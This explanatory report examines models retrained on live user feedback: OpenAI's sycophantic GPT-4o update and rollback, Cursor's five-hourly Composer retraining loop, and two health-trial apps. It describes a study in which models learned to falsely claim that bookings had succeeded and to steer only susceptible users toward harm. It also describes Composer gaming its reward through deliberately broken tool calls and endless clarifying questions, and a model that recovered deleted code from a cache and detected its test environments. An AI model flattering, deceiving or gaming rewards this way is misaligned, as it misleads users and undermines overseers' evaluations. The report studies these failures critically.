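### Why the A/B test missed the flattery

OpenAI's A/B tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, users' preferences between pairs of answers, and how people used ChatGPT. Training had just pushed the model towards answers that earned a thumbs-up, so a good result mostly confirmed that the training had worked. Neither the training nor the tests could show whether users' approval was the right goal. By contrast, Meta caught a bad version of its chat characters in a live test because the test measured how much people chatted, which was different from the reward model's score.

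A larger test would only have measured approval more precisely. Staged exposure would also have failed if OpenAI had checked only approval at each stage. A guardrail metric could have stopped the launch only if someone had already built a measure of sycophancy.

Harm can also come long after a user rates an answer. Suppose 100 people ask whether to leave a secure job for a weak business plan. A frank version of the model would earn 60 thumbs-ups and a flattering one 75. The test would record a gain of 15 points that day, but not the savings some of those people lose over the next year. OpenAI said in its first statement about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

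Like Instacart's shoppers, individual users had trouble noticing the problem, because someone who hears that her idea is brilliant can't tell whether ChatGPT says the same to everyone. Still, people complained publicly about unearned praise after the release. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, so it is unclear whether the average user disliked the update.

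### The rollback

OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation. On Monday they began returning all users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

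The prompt change was quick, but OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report on a later model, notes that system prompts affect a model's answers less than further training does. The rollback removed HH completely, but restored a version from late March, called GG, that was also too flattering. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged at the time that more than one recent update had this fault. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

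Rolling back an update helps only if the earlier version is better. If a company compares each update only with the one before it, and the slightly more flattering version wins each test, it may eventually have no recent version worth restoring. It can guard against this by also comparing new versions with a much older one.

### Learning whom to manipulate

Several months before HH, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had tested how far a model might go to win approval. They used small language models, mainly one with 8 billion parameters, and simulated the users with other models that rated conversations thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round, the researchers retrained the model on the rated conversations and ran another round, as a company might with real users.

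In one setting, a simulated user wanted to book a trip, but the booking software failed out of the user's sight. The model got poor ratings for admitting the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users in therapy-like conversations wanted approval for harmful behaviour such as drug abuse or violence, and rewarded the model for giving it. Within a few rounds of training, the model began to encourage such behaviour.

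Most real users would not reward such advice, so the researchers reduced the share who did to 2%. The model learned to recognise those users from their background information and gave such advice only to them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This earned the highest reward because each group got the answers it rated well. The background information described the susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the model still learned to target them without these descriptions.

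Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original. An A/B test that reported only average approval would probably have favoured the manipulative version, because 98% of users had no reason to complain and the other 2% were pleased.

The researchers tried two remedies. Adding safety examples to the training data hardly reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the data, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the trained model replaced its false claims with attempts to talk users out of the trip, for example by mentioning bad weather.

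These experiments show that approval can teach a model to manipulate people, but they do not measure how often this happens in real products. The researchers designed the simulated users to be manipulable. They did not test the models on real people, saying that doing so would be expensive and might be unethical.

### How much flattery comes from approval

Models may become sycophantic before they receive any feedback on which answers people prefer. In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), Yang, Zehr and colleagues tested three open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, after each stage of training. After learning from example answers, the models were on average about as sycophantic as the finished versions. Training on preferred and rejected answers then raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

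A company that stopped using thumbs-up clicks would therefore probably still have a sycophantic model. But this doesn't rule out OpenAI's explanation of HH, because the three models learned from fixed sets of preferences rather than from clicks by a product's users, and a later stage of training can make a large difference. In one of the three models, a final stage that rewarded answers a computer could check raised the rate of agreement with users' opinions from 82% to 94%.

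Other recent work measures sycophancy in finished models. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues, which found that AI systems approve of users' actions more often than people do, even when those actions are unsafe or unethical. But *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that a model's sycophancy score can change substantially when a user asks a question instead of making a claim. It also warns that the AI judges that usually assign these scores may not have been checked against human opinion. A company that uses one such score as a guardrail therefore still needs people to read the model's answers.

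### Allegations and evidence of harm

OpenAI acknowledged that behaviour like HH's could raise concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour, but it reported no measured harm. Because HH was available for less than a week, most accounts of serious harm concern GPT-4o over a longer period.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases are disturbing, but they can't show how many of the people would have had a crisis without ChatGPT.

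The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, allege that GPT-4o's sycophancy and humanlike manner led to his death, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI denies this and says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began years before he used ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Raine began discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March, so the case mainly concerns versions earlier than HH.

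A later Fortune article (2025) describes another lawsuit, over a murder-suicide, which alleges that OpenAI deliberately made its chatbot sycophantic and squeezed months of safety testing into a week. Courthouse News reports that a federal judge let a related case proceed alongside the one in state court. That ruling was procedural and did not address whether ChatGPT caused harm.

In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). The cases concern GPT-4o as a product, not just the April update (Tech Justice Law Project, *Case Update*). Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, claiming that the models' sycophancy is evidence that the company tried to manipulate users and make them dependent (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits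 Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Families were still pursuing their cases in December (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*).

The evidence for less dramatic harms is stronger. Yang and colleagues cite studies that found sycophantic models made people less inclined to act for others' benefit, more dependent on AI and more overconfident.

After launching GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. This doesn't mean ChatGPT caused the symptoms, because people who are already ill also use it.

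The A/B test of HH could have helped show whether HH caused distress in users if OpenAI had assigned versions at random and looked for signs of distress in each group. But the company was not yet searching conversations for such signs. It would also have needed a large test, because a small one can't reliably detect such a rare harm.

### Measuring slow effects with consent

Milder effects, such as loneliness, are easier to study because they can occur in many people. In late 2024 OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran a month-long study of 981 people and found that those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst social and mental outcomes on average. But participants had some choice over how much they used it, and lonely people may use it more.

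Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* by paying people to stop using AI assistants. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks, and randomly assigned them to stop for two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked whether participants had used ChatGPT on another device. Participants gave informed consent, and Stanford University's ethics board approved the study. Those who complied received $80 for two weeks or $5.71 for one day, in addition to payment for the surveys.

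Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that gave up AI for longer. This is a small effect. If 100 people were ranked from most to least lonely, it would move someone in the middle down about four places. The group also saw more people in person and felt better supported. Some participants described asking relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from AI. The researchers found no clear effect on mood, general well-being or time spent working. Two weeks after the study, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey.

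The main result is only modestly strong. If giving up AI had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time. Participants knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness, so their expectations may have influenced their answers. About 26% of the one-day group did not complete the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group, although the result held after the researchers adjusted for this. The study excluded people who would not give up AI for $40 a week, and they may be the ones who depend on it most.

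The study measured the effect of using AI assistants at all, rather than the effect of flattery. But OpenAI could use a similar design to compare two versions of ChatGPT. Volunteers would agree to use either version for several weeks without knowing which one they had, then answer questions about their friendships, sleep and decisions. A simple comparison would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.10 standard deviations. A company with hundreds of millions of users could easily recruit that many, though the test would delay a launch by weeks.

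### What OpenAI promised and what it did

OpenAI promised a long list of changes after the rollback. Some are much easier to check from outside than others:

| Promise | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before launch | OpenAI published results for GPT-5 in August 2025 |
| Give users a choice of personalities | Users had this choice by October 2025 |
| Explain even subtle updates and their limitations | OpenAI published safety results for an update of 3 October 2025, more than three weeks later |
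| Block launches over bad behaviour, even when A/B results look good | Hard to verify, since the public never sees a blocked version |
| Give expert testers more influence | Hard to verify, since the discussions are internal |
| Let volunteers try some versions early | Unclear |
| Give long-term satisfaction more weight in training | Unclear |

The changes to training seem to have worked, at least at first. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of prompts, GPT-5's main model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. Unlike the earlier tests, these measured sycophancy. But if OpenAI judged the results by the same kind of score it had used in training, the model could have learned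 to avoid what the score detected while flattering people in other ways.

Evidence from outside OpenAI is therefore valuable. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns in longer conversations. The MIT researchers who had worked with OpenAI also found that GPT-5 responded much better in simulated crises. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the October update, which more than 170 mental health experts helped develop, cut by 65% to 80% the number of responses that fell short of the company's standards. OpenAI also created a test for emotional reliance.

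The commercial pressure remained. Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder than GPT-4o. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Making ChatGPT friendlier again carries a risk. *Pander Score* (2026) cites a Nature paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, which found that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

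OpenAI also continued to train on users' preferences. GPT-5 included a router, software that decided whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model should answer each question. OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals such as when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and whether answers were correct. Checking correctness gives some protection against flattery on questions that have a right answer, but not on questions such as whether to leave a job.

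## Cursor's coding agent and its retraining every few hours

In 2026 the software company Cursor described a process that could release five new versions of its coding agent, Composer, in about a day. OpenAI took about a year to release five major updates to GPT-4o. Composer works inside Cursor's code editor, where it can read and edit a developer's files, run commands and search the web. Each version stays fixed while people use it, so this is batch retraining, but the batches follow so closely that Cursor calls the method "real-time" reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some of its actions and penalising others.

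### When a suggestion is worth showing

Cursor first used the method on Tab, a simpler model that guesses a developer's next change as they type. The developer can press the Tab key to accept the guess or ignore it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. Wrong guesses are distracting, and a developer's next change is sometimes impossible to predict, so Tab needed to learn when to show nothing.

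One solution is a second model that filters out weak suggestions. In 2022, GitHub Copilot, a rival product, used such a filter to hide any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor's engineers instead trained Tab itself to avoid weak suggestions. They explain the idea with a simplified reward of 0.75 for a suggestion the developer accepts, −0.25 for one the developer rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25.

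| Chance of acceptance | Average reward for showing it | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.15 | Show nothing |
| 25% | 0 | Either |
| 40% | +0.15 | Show it |

By choosing the 25% threshold, the engineers decided how much distraction to accept for a useful suggestion. Tab will show a suggestion even if it has an almost 75% chance of being wrong. Rewards of 0.5 and −0.5 would raise the threshold to 50%. The reward Cursor actually used also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether Tab can jump to another part of the code.

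The new Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and developers accepted a 28% higher share of them, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). If developers used to accept 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now see 79 and still accept about 30. That is a clear improvement if the accepted code is good. But a developer may accept a flawed suggestion because living with it is less work than fixing it, and the model is rewarded for that acceptance like any other.

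### A new version every five hours

Before the live loop, Cursor trained Composer mainly in simulated coding projects. A computer that runs commands is fairly easy to simulate, but the person giving the instructions is not. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how Cursor used real people instead:

1. Cursor serves the current version and collects billions of tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, from people's sessions.
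2. Software turns users' reactions into rewards.
3. The training system adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make rewarded actions more likely.
4. Cursor runs the new version through a set of tests to check that it is not significantly worse than the last one.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases it and the loop starts again.

A full cycle takes about five hours. Users get the new version through Auto, a setting that leaves the choice of model to Cursor.

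The cycle has to be short because the training data should come from the version being trained ("on-policy" data). Suppose version 1 asks a clarifying question in 10% of tasks, and those tasks go better than the rest. Training raises the share to 20% in version 2, which is enough to annoy users. Version 1's records don't show this annoyance because users hadn't yet used a model that asked so often. More training on those records would raise the share further, so Cursor has to release version 2 to find out that it should stop raising it.

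Experimenting on users is therefore part of the method. Each training step needs people to try the latest version, and the model's behaviour must vary somewhat at random so that training can reinforce whatever works. When two developers make similar requests, one may by chance get an immediate edit and the other a question. Each step also needs a very large number of user reactions, because individual reactions are noisy.

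Cursor A/B tested the method on Composer 1.5. The agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the developer's code, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest. If one reply in ten previously drew a dissatisfied follow-up and the 3.13% is a relative change, the method would prevent about three such messages per thousand replies. Cursor has enough traffic to measure a difference that small, but Jackson and colleagues do not report the number of users, the length of the test, the margins of error or how long an edit had to remain in the code to count.

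Like OpenAI's test of thumbs-up clicks, Cursor's test mostly measured approval. Complaints can fall because annoyed developers have switched to another model, and replies can get faster because the agent checks less of its work. None of the three figures measures whether the code was correct or secure.

Cursor does not mention the five-hour loop in its announcements of later models, such as *Introducing Composer 2.5* and *Introducing Grok 4.7*, so it is unclear whether the company still updates any agent this often.

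### Two ways to avoid a penalty

Composer learned two forms of reward hacking in live use. The first involved tool calls, the instructions an agent uses to read a file or run a command. If a call was invalid, perhaps because it was badly formatted, Cursor discarded the whole example from the training data. Composer therefore learned to avoid the penalty for failure by deliberately making an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task.

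Suppose success earns 1 and failure earns −1. A task with a 20% chance of success then has an average reward of −0.6, so the agent does better to make a broken call, which carries no penalty. Tab could also avoid a penalty by doing nothing, as its designers intended. Composer's way of avoiding one was an unintended result of how engineers cleaned the data. They fixed it by counting broken calls as failures, so in this example a broken call would earn −1 and the agent would do better to attempt the task. Jackson and colleagues do not explain how they discovered the problem.

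Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, and this second hack was harder to recognise because the questions seemed considerate. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could lose reward for writing bad code but not for writing none. If a developer asked it to reorganise the payment system, it might ask which files mattered most, then whether to preserve the old format, and still not have written any code.

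Cursor wanted the agent to ask some of these questions, since guessing at an ambiguous request can do a lot of damage. But its reward function never made asking another question worse than editing. The share of responses with edits would have collapsed if nobody had intervened. Staff noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function until the share stabilised. They have not published the new formula.

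An edit rate is a useful guardrail metric because it doesn't rely on users' approval. But it doesn't show how many questions the agent should ask, so somebody still has to read conversations and judge whether the questions were sensible.

### What users notice and what they miss

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, because a model can exploit any fault in how the company collects data or calculates rewards. But they think it is harder to get away with. In a simulation, a cheating model gets a higher score, whereas "real users trying to get things done are less forgiving". They describe each attempted hack as a bug report.

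The argument holds for failures that people notice immediately. A developer whose program won't start will complain or undo the edit, usually within the hour in which Cursor collects most of its feedback. Live use also removes some of the model's opportunities to cheat. While training Composer 2.5 on simulated tasks, Cursor deleted features from existing programs and asked the model to rebuild them. In one case, the model recovered details of a deleted function from a leftover cache file. It couldn't do this when a developer asks for a new feature, because there is no earlier version to recover.

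However, Cursor caught that cheating too, with monitoring software, so a simulation doesn't necessarily hide it. Both live hacks worked because users' displeasure had no effect on the reward. For example, Cursor had thrown away the examples with broken tool calls, so a developer's anger about one didn't count. Jackson and colleagues write that a higher reward means a better model if the reward "truly captures what users want", but the two hacks show how easily that condition can fail.

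Security flaws are a harder case because the user may be satisfied with the flawed code. Suppose a developer asks for a page where customers can look up their orders. Composer writes one that works, but anyone who changes a number in the web address can read a stranger's order. The developer tests it with her own account and keeps the code. Within an hour, the system records a success. If someone discovers the flaw six weeks later, Cursor may have released about 200 more versions, all trained partly on data that counts this code as a success. Composer might have received a lower reward if it had taken longer to write a more careful page or asked who should have access.

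Code that is hard to maintain causes a similar problem. It may survive for months because developers are afraid to change it, and an edit that stays in place looks like a good one. Cursor could learn more by tracking whether colleagues rejected the code in review or it later caused a failure. But Cursor would have to follow customers' code for months, which many companies would refuse, and the results would come too late for a five-hour cycle.

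Cursor expects future agents to work alone for hours before the user looks at the result. Jackson and colleagues think this will make feedback rarer but clearer, since people will judge finished work instead of a single edit. That should help with visible faults, but it won't help with flaws the user doesn't know how to look for.

Some users want results that harm other people. Reuters' *Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX’s Cursor AI tool to hack seven companies* (2026) describes a group that used Cursor to help break into a Belgian chemical company and at least six other firms. Cursor offers models from several companies, so the hackers may not have used Composer. But a reward based on user satisfaction does not distinguish a successful break-in from a successful repair. Attackers could also try to influence the training by opening many accounts and accepting only code that installs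 a package they control. Large batches dilute the influence of a few hostile users but offer less protection against thousands of coordinated accounts, especially on a rare task.

### Tests before each release

Cursor's main protection against a bad update is the testing it does between training and release. One of the tests, CursorBench, uses tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions. Half of these tasks require changes to at least 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 lines in two widely used public tests, and their instructions are much shorter and vaguer. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives these differences as reasons not to rely on public tests. Cursor also tests how its models handle ambiguous requests, follow instructions, respond to interruptions and avoid editing when someone has only asked a question. It also judges code quality, but lists no separate test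 for security.

These are sensible tests, and the one for unwanted editing checks for the opposite problem to Composer asking too many questions. But Cursor's engineers are unusually skilled users. A beginner who can't read the code is more likely to keep a dangerous edit, and tasks taken from experts' work may not reveal that.

Models may also behave differently in Cursor's tests than in real use. Federico Cassano, Composer 2's research lead, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and then tries tricks to earn more reward. Test scores can also be too high because of what was in a model's training data. Cursor acknowledges in *Introducing Grok 4.5* that an old copy of its code accidentally entered that model's training data, which gave the model an advantage on CursorBench.

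Frequent releases can also let small declines in quality accumulate unnoticed. Suppose the tests can detect a 1% fall in quality but not a 0.1% fall, and each version is 0.1% worse than the one before. Every version passes, yet after 50 releases, or about ten days, the agent is nearly 5% worse. Comparing each candidate with a much older version would expose the decline, as it would with ChatGPT's gradual drift towards flattery.

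Jackson and colleagues don't describe a fallback for a bad version that passes the tests, though some health apps have one. Cursor could presumably restore an earlier version within hours, but the faulty code would remain in users' projects, and users would need to know which version had written it.

### Other models that learn from live use

Other companies have begun to build similar loops. According to ZenML, which collects case studies of AI in business, Shopify runs one for an agent that writes queries to its software in the GraphQL language. The company trains the agent on data from its use and reports quality at least equal to that of leading models at 96% lower cost. Such savings give companies a strong reason to train on their customers' activity even when an outside model already works well.

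*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) offers continual learning as a service for agents already in use, which could bring live retraining to companies that have no staff to watch for strange behaviour. The technique is still difficult to use with agents. Malde (2026) warns in *Scaling up Continual Learning* of problems when an agent makes a long series of tool calls, including training hints that leak into what the model learns.

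Researchers can test some of these methods without experimenting on anyone. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* applied its method to WildChat, a collection of past conversations, and improved how well models followed instructions without weakening their other abilities. This is a good first test, but researchers can't learn from past conversations how people would react to the retrained model.

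Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* predicts that companies will first adopt cheaper kinds of learning, such as saved memories and revised instructions that a person approves. These are easier to inspect and reverse than changes to a model's weights, because a company can delete a bad instruction but can't easily find and remove what a model learned from one bad week of data.

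### Sharing data and trying new versions

Cursor's *Terms of Service* bar the company from training on a user's code, prompts or suggestions unless the user has explicitly agreed. A setting called Privacy Mode controls this. According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, Cursor may store and train on code, prompts and what people do in the editor when the setting is off, but promises not to train on customers' data when it is on. Cursor's *Privacy and data* adds that the setting is on by default for teams, and that administrators can stop members from turning it off.

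Individual users choose whether to allow training when they create an account, and some make mistakes. Someone who wrote a guide for DeleteMe, a privacy company, allowed it by accident. Even if users refuse, Cursor's privacy policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that records companies' terms, allows training on content they report as feedback. A developer who keeps her code private but reports a bad answer may therefore let Cursor train on the code in that report. The terms separately let Cursor use technical logs to improve its service, and it is unclear whether a record that someone accepted a suggestion counts as a technical log.

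Privacy Mode lets people withhold their data but not opt out of trying new versions. More than half of users had the setting on, according to a Cursor security page quoted on the company's forum in *Grok-Code-Fast-1 Data Retention/Training Policy (Free Period)*. Composer would therefore have learned from the other users, who probably include fewer companies with confidential code. But anyone whose Auto setting selected Composer could receive the retrained model, including people who had withheld their data.

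Cursor's terms allow it to change the service at any time without notice. They also make users responsible for checking suggestions and for any damage if they let the agent run code automatically. Cursor published the five-hour retraining cycle on its research blog, but someone who read only the terms and the privacy overview would not learn that the agent they used in the morning might have been replaced by the afternoon. Agreeing to both pages is therefore poor evidence of informed consent to continuous experiments. Most developers can at least inspect the code before they use it, but the customers whose data it will handle cannot.

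A user's agreement to share data can also remain in effect after the company is sold. Cursor trained Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceXAI, the AI division of SpaceX, on trillions of tokens of Cursor data. Yet in its entry in Slack's app directory, Cursor promises to use such data "never for third-party training". SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026), after Grok 4.5 went on sale. Cursor might reply that a jointly trained model was its own, but few users who agreed to help improve a code editor would have expected their data to be used this way. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reports a separate inquiry during the development of an assistant called Grok Bot, but an inquiry does not establish that any confidential data reached SpaceX.

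Companies can ask more clearly for permission to train on customer data. The rival editor Zed trains on it only if the customer explicitly opts in, and lets people share feedback one conversation at a time. This makes it easier for them to share a conversation about a harmless script and withhold one that contains a client's code.

Cursor could also ask developers separately whether it may learn from their work and whether it may give them versions released only a few hours earlier. Those who declined the new versions could use an agent that changed once a month, with a notice of what was new. Among developers willing to use either, Cursor could randomly assign some to the monthly version. After several months, it could ask both groups to submit code for a security review and check whether the small gains in approval had come with more flaws.

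## Health apps that learn during a clinical trial

The American health app Oralytics encouraged people to brush their teeth well, and another, MiWaves, offered young adults help cutting down on cannabis. Both used online learning, updating themselves on a fixed schedule during a clinical trial without an engineer approving each new version. Everyone who tried the apps had volunteered for a trial that an ethics board had approved, whereas Cursor could send its users a newly retrained agent without asking them to join an experiment.

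### What the apps chose and what earned a reward

*Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes both trials. Oralytics ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 adults from dental clinics at the University of California, Los Angeles. Each participant used an electric toothbrush with sensors and had to agree to let researchers collect data on their brushing at home for ten weeks. MiWaves ran from March to May 2024 with 122 people aged 18 to 25, recruited through social media. Participants used cannabis at least three times a week, had some wish to use less, and kept the app for 30 days.

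Twice a day, each app's algorithm chose whether to send a participant a message. If it chose to send one, other software picked the message at random from prepared material, such as feedback on the person's brushing or news that they had won a small gift for a charity. Because the algorithm only decided whether to send a message, researchers could tell people beforehand nearly everything it might do, which the maker of a chatbot can't do.

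The reward in Oralytics was the quality of the next brushing, measured in seconds, minus a penalty for sending a message. The penalty applied only when someone had recently received many messages, and the threshold was lower for people already brushing well. The designers added it because people start to ignore an app that interrupts them too often. If a message would add five seconds to tonight's brushing but carried a penalty of eight, sending nothing would earn a higher reward.

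MiWaves scored engagement from 0 to 3 as its reward, based on whether participants answered the app's twice-daily surveys and used its suggestions. The designers assumed that people who used the app more would use less cannabis. The algorithm's decisions depended partly on recent cannabis use, but the reward did not include it, so a participant who smoked more while answering every survey could still earn the top score.

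Oralytics updated its rules every Sunday and MiWaves every day. Both pooled data across participants, so one participant's behaviour could change the messages another received. In *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) simulated the Oralytics trial with and without pooling. Pooling raised average brushing quality only slightly, from 69.4 seconds to 69.7.

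### Tests before launch and a frozen protocol

*Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions*, by Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), calls the design of such an algorithm a "one-way door", because changing it during a registered trial can invalidate the results. The Oralytics team therefore fixed the reward, the information the algorithm used and the update schedule before the trial began, so that only the algorithm's estimates could change. This meant the ethics board could review a fixed design, although nobody could say what the algorithm would learn.

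The team first tested candidate algorithms on simulated people. Its earlier brushing data came from people who had received no messages, so the team asked experts what size of effect a message could plausibly have and simulated several sizes. Trella and colleagues recommend also simulating people whose reactions differ or change over time. They suggest checking results for the worst-off quarter of users as well as the average, since an algorithm can raise the average while doing badly for some people.

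A simulation can only include reactions that somebody has thought of, so the team tested the software on its own staff, then on nine participants for five weeks, before starting the main trial.

### Limits on the odds

Ordinary Thompson sampling can push the chance of choosing an option almost to 0 or 1. Both apps used a version that kept the chance of sending a message between 20% and 80%. It worked as follows:

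1. From the data so far, the algorithm formed a curve of plausible values for x, the extra reward from sending this person a message now.
2. It converted each value into a probability with the formula 0.2 + 0.6 ÷ (1 + c × e^(−bx))^k, where b, c and k were constants set in advance. If a message seemed very harmful, the result was close to 0.2. If it seemed very helpful, the result was close to 0.8.
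3. It averaged these probabilities over the whole curve and sent a message with that probability.

The limits protected participants from getting too many messages or too few. Oralytics decided whether to message each person 140 times over ten weeks, so the expected number of messages per person was always between 28 and 112.

The 20% minimum probability also protected the later analysis. To estimate what would have happened under a different rule, researchers weight each choice by one divided by its probability, much as Eva's designers did with travellers. With a 20% minimum, no weight can exceed five. A choice made with a probability of 1% would have a weight of 100, so a single unusual evening could distort the results.

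Someone who gains nothing from the messages will still get about 28 of them, which is a small burden when the messages are about toothbrushing.

### Red, yellow and green problems

Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, propose a standard they call algorithm fidelity. It requires a learning algorithm to keep participants safe and to leave data that researchers can use after the trial. The 2026 paper by Trella and colleagues turns this into a monitoring system with three levels of severity:

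- Red problems spoil a participant's experience or the usefulness of the data, for example by sending someone far too many messages. Staff must fix them immediately.
- Yellow problems stop the algorithm from learning or from using its latest rules. They are less urgent because the app can usually carry on with older rules.
- Green problems need a written record, so that analysts can allow for them later.

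The software emailed staff when it detected a problem. Oralytics staff also reviewed a dashboard every day, while MiWaves staff received a daily summary of the past week's choices. The Oralytics team had less than two months to build its monitoring system, so it used broad alerts and then spent more time looking for the cause of each problem. The MiWaves team learned from this and wrote more specific alerts.

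For one of the red checks, Oralytics staff looked for anyone who had received a message at every opportunity in the past week, or at none. MiWaves had an automatic version, which flagged anyone who had received messages at more than 80% of the week's 14 opportunities, or at fewer than 20%. It also flagged any probability of sending a message that fell outside 20% to 80%. Trella and colleagues report that none of these checks found a problem.

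The lack of reported alarms from the check on probabilities is weak evidence that the algorithm behaved well, because the formula can't produce a number outside the range unless the software is broken. The lack of reported alarms from MiWaves' weekly check is odd. Even if every choice had been a coin toss, each participant would have had about a 1.3% chance per week of crossing one of the limits. Over four weeks, 122 participants should have set off about six alarms by chance, and more if the odds were uneven. Staff may have dismissed such alarms as chance, or the check may have worked differently from its published description.

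### Three fallbacks

Oralytics' first fallback was a schedule stored on the participant's phone. Every morning the software planned messages for the rest of that person's time in the trial. It used current data for that day's choices and estimates for the next two weeks, and made each later choice at random with even odds. The phone downloaded the new schedule when the participant opened the app. If the server failed, the phone used the last schedule it had. One weakness is that people who rarely opened the app got messages from old schedules even when everything worked, and they may have been the ones who most needed well-timed messages.

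The second fallback was for times when the algorithm could not make a decision. Other software then sent a message with a probability of one half, so participants still got some messages and researchers still knew the probability of each choice.

The third, in MiWaves, was to keep using the last valid rules if an update failed. Oralytics had a related safeguard that stored faulty data without letting the algorithm learn from it.

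The main faults were as follows:

| App | Fault | People affected | What took over | Time to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oralytics | The algorithm crashed twice | 23 the first time, 24 the second | Schedule on the phone | By the next day |
| Oralytics | The algorithm lost contact with its database three times | One, one and five | 50–50 choice | Database restarted; cause unknown |
| Oralytics | Data from the app was missing or garbled | Two | Faulty data left out of learning | Lasted six days for one person, two for the other |
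| Oralytics | The server sent blank schedules | Some; number not given | Nothing | Next business day |
| MiWaves | The algorithm failed to make a choice twice | 37 in total | 50–50 choice | Not given |
| MiWaves | One participant got the choice meant for another | Not given | Nothing | Within a day |
| MiWaves | The server ran out of memory and crashed twice | Not given | Last valid rules, after one crash | Next day for the failed update |

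Trella and colleagues list 94 participants affected by the Oralytics crashes, more than were in the trial, because they count the same people again on each day of a crash. They also say in one place that MiWaves needed a fallback three times, and in another that it needed one twice.

### Problems the alerts missed

Staff discovered the blank schedules when they noticed that very few participants had any messages planned. The algorithm was working correctly, but the server had not waited long enough to collect everyone's schedule. Trella and colleagues classify the fault as green because it lay outside the algorithm. It would make more sense to rank such faults by their effect on people, since a participant who receives no messages is affected the same way whichever program caused the fault.

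The mix-up in MiWaves happened on the first day. Staff removed some people who had joined fraudulently, but the algorithm received no record of this, so its list of participants no longer matched the real one. The team classified the problem as yellow. That is reasonable if the worst result is an unwanted message about mindfulness, but the same fault in an app that adjusted insulin doses could be fatal.

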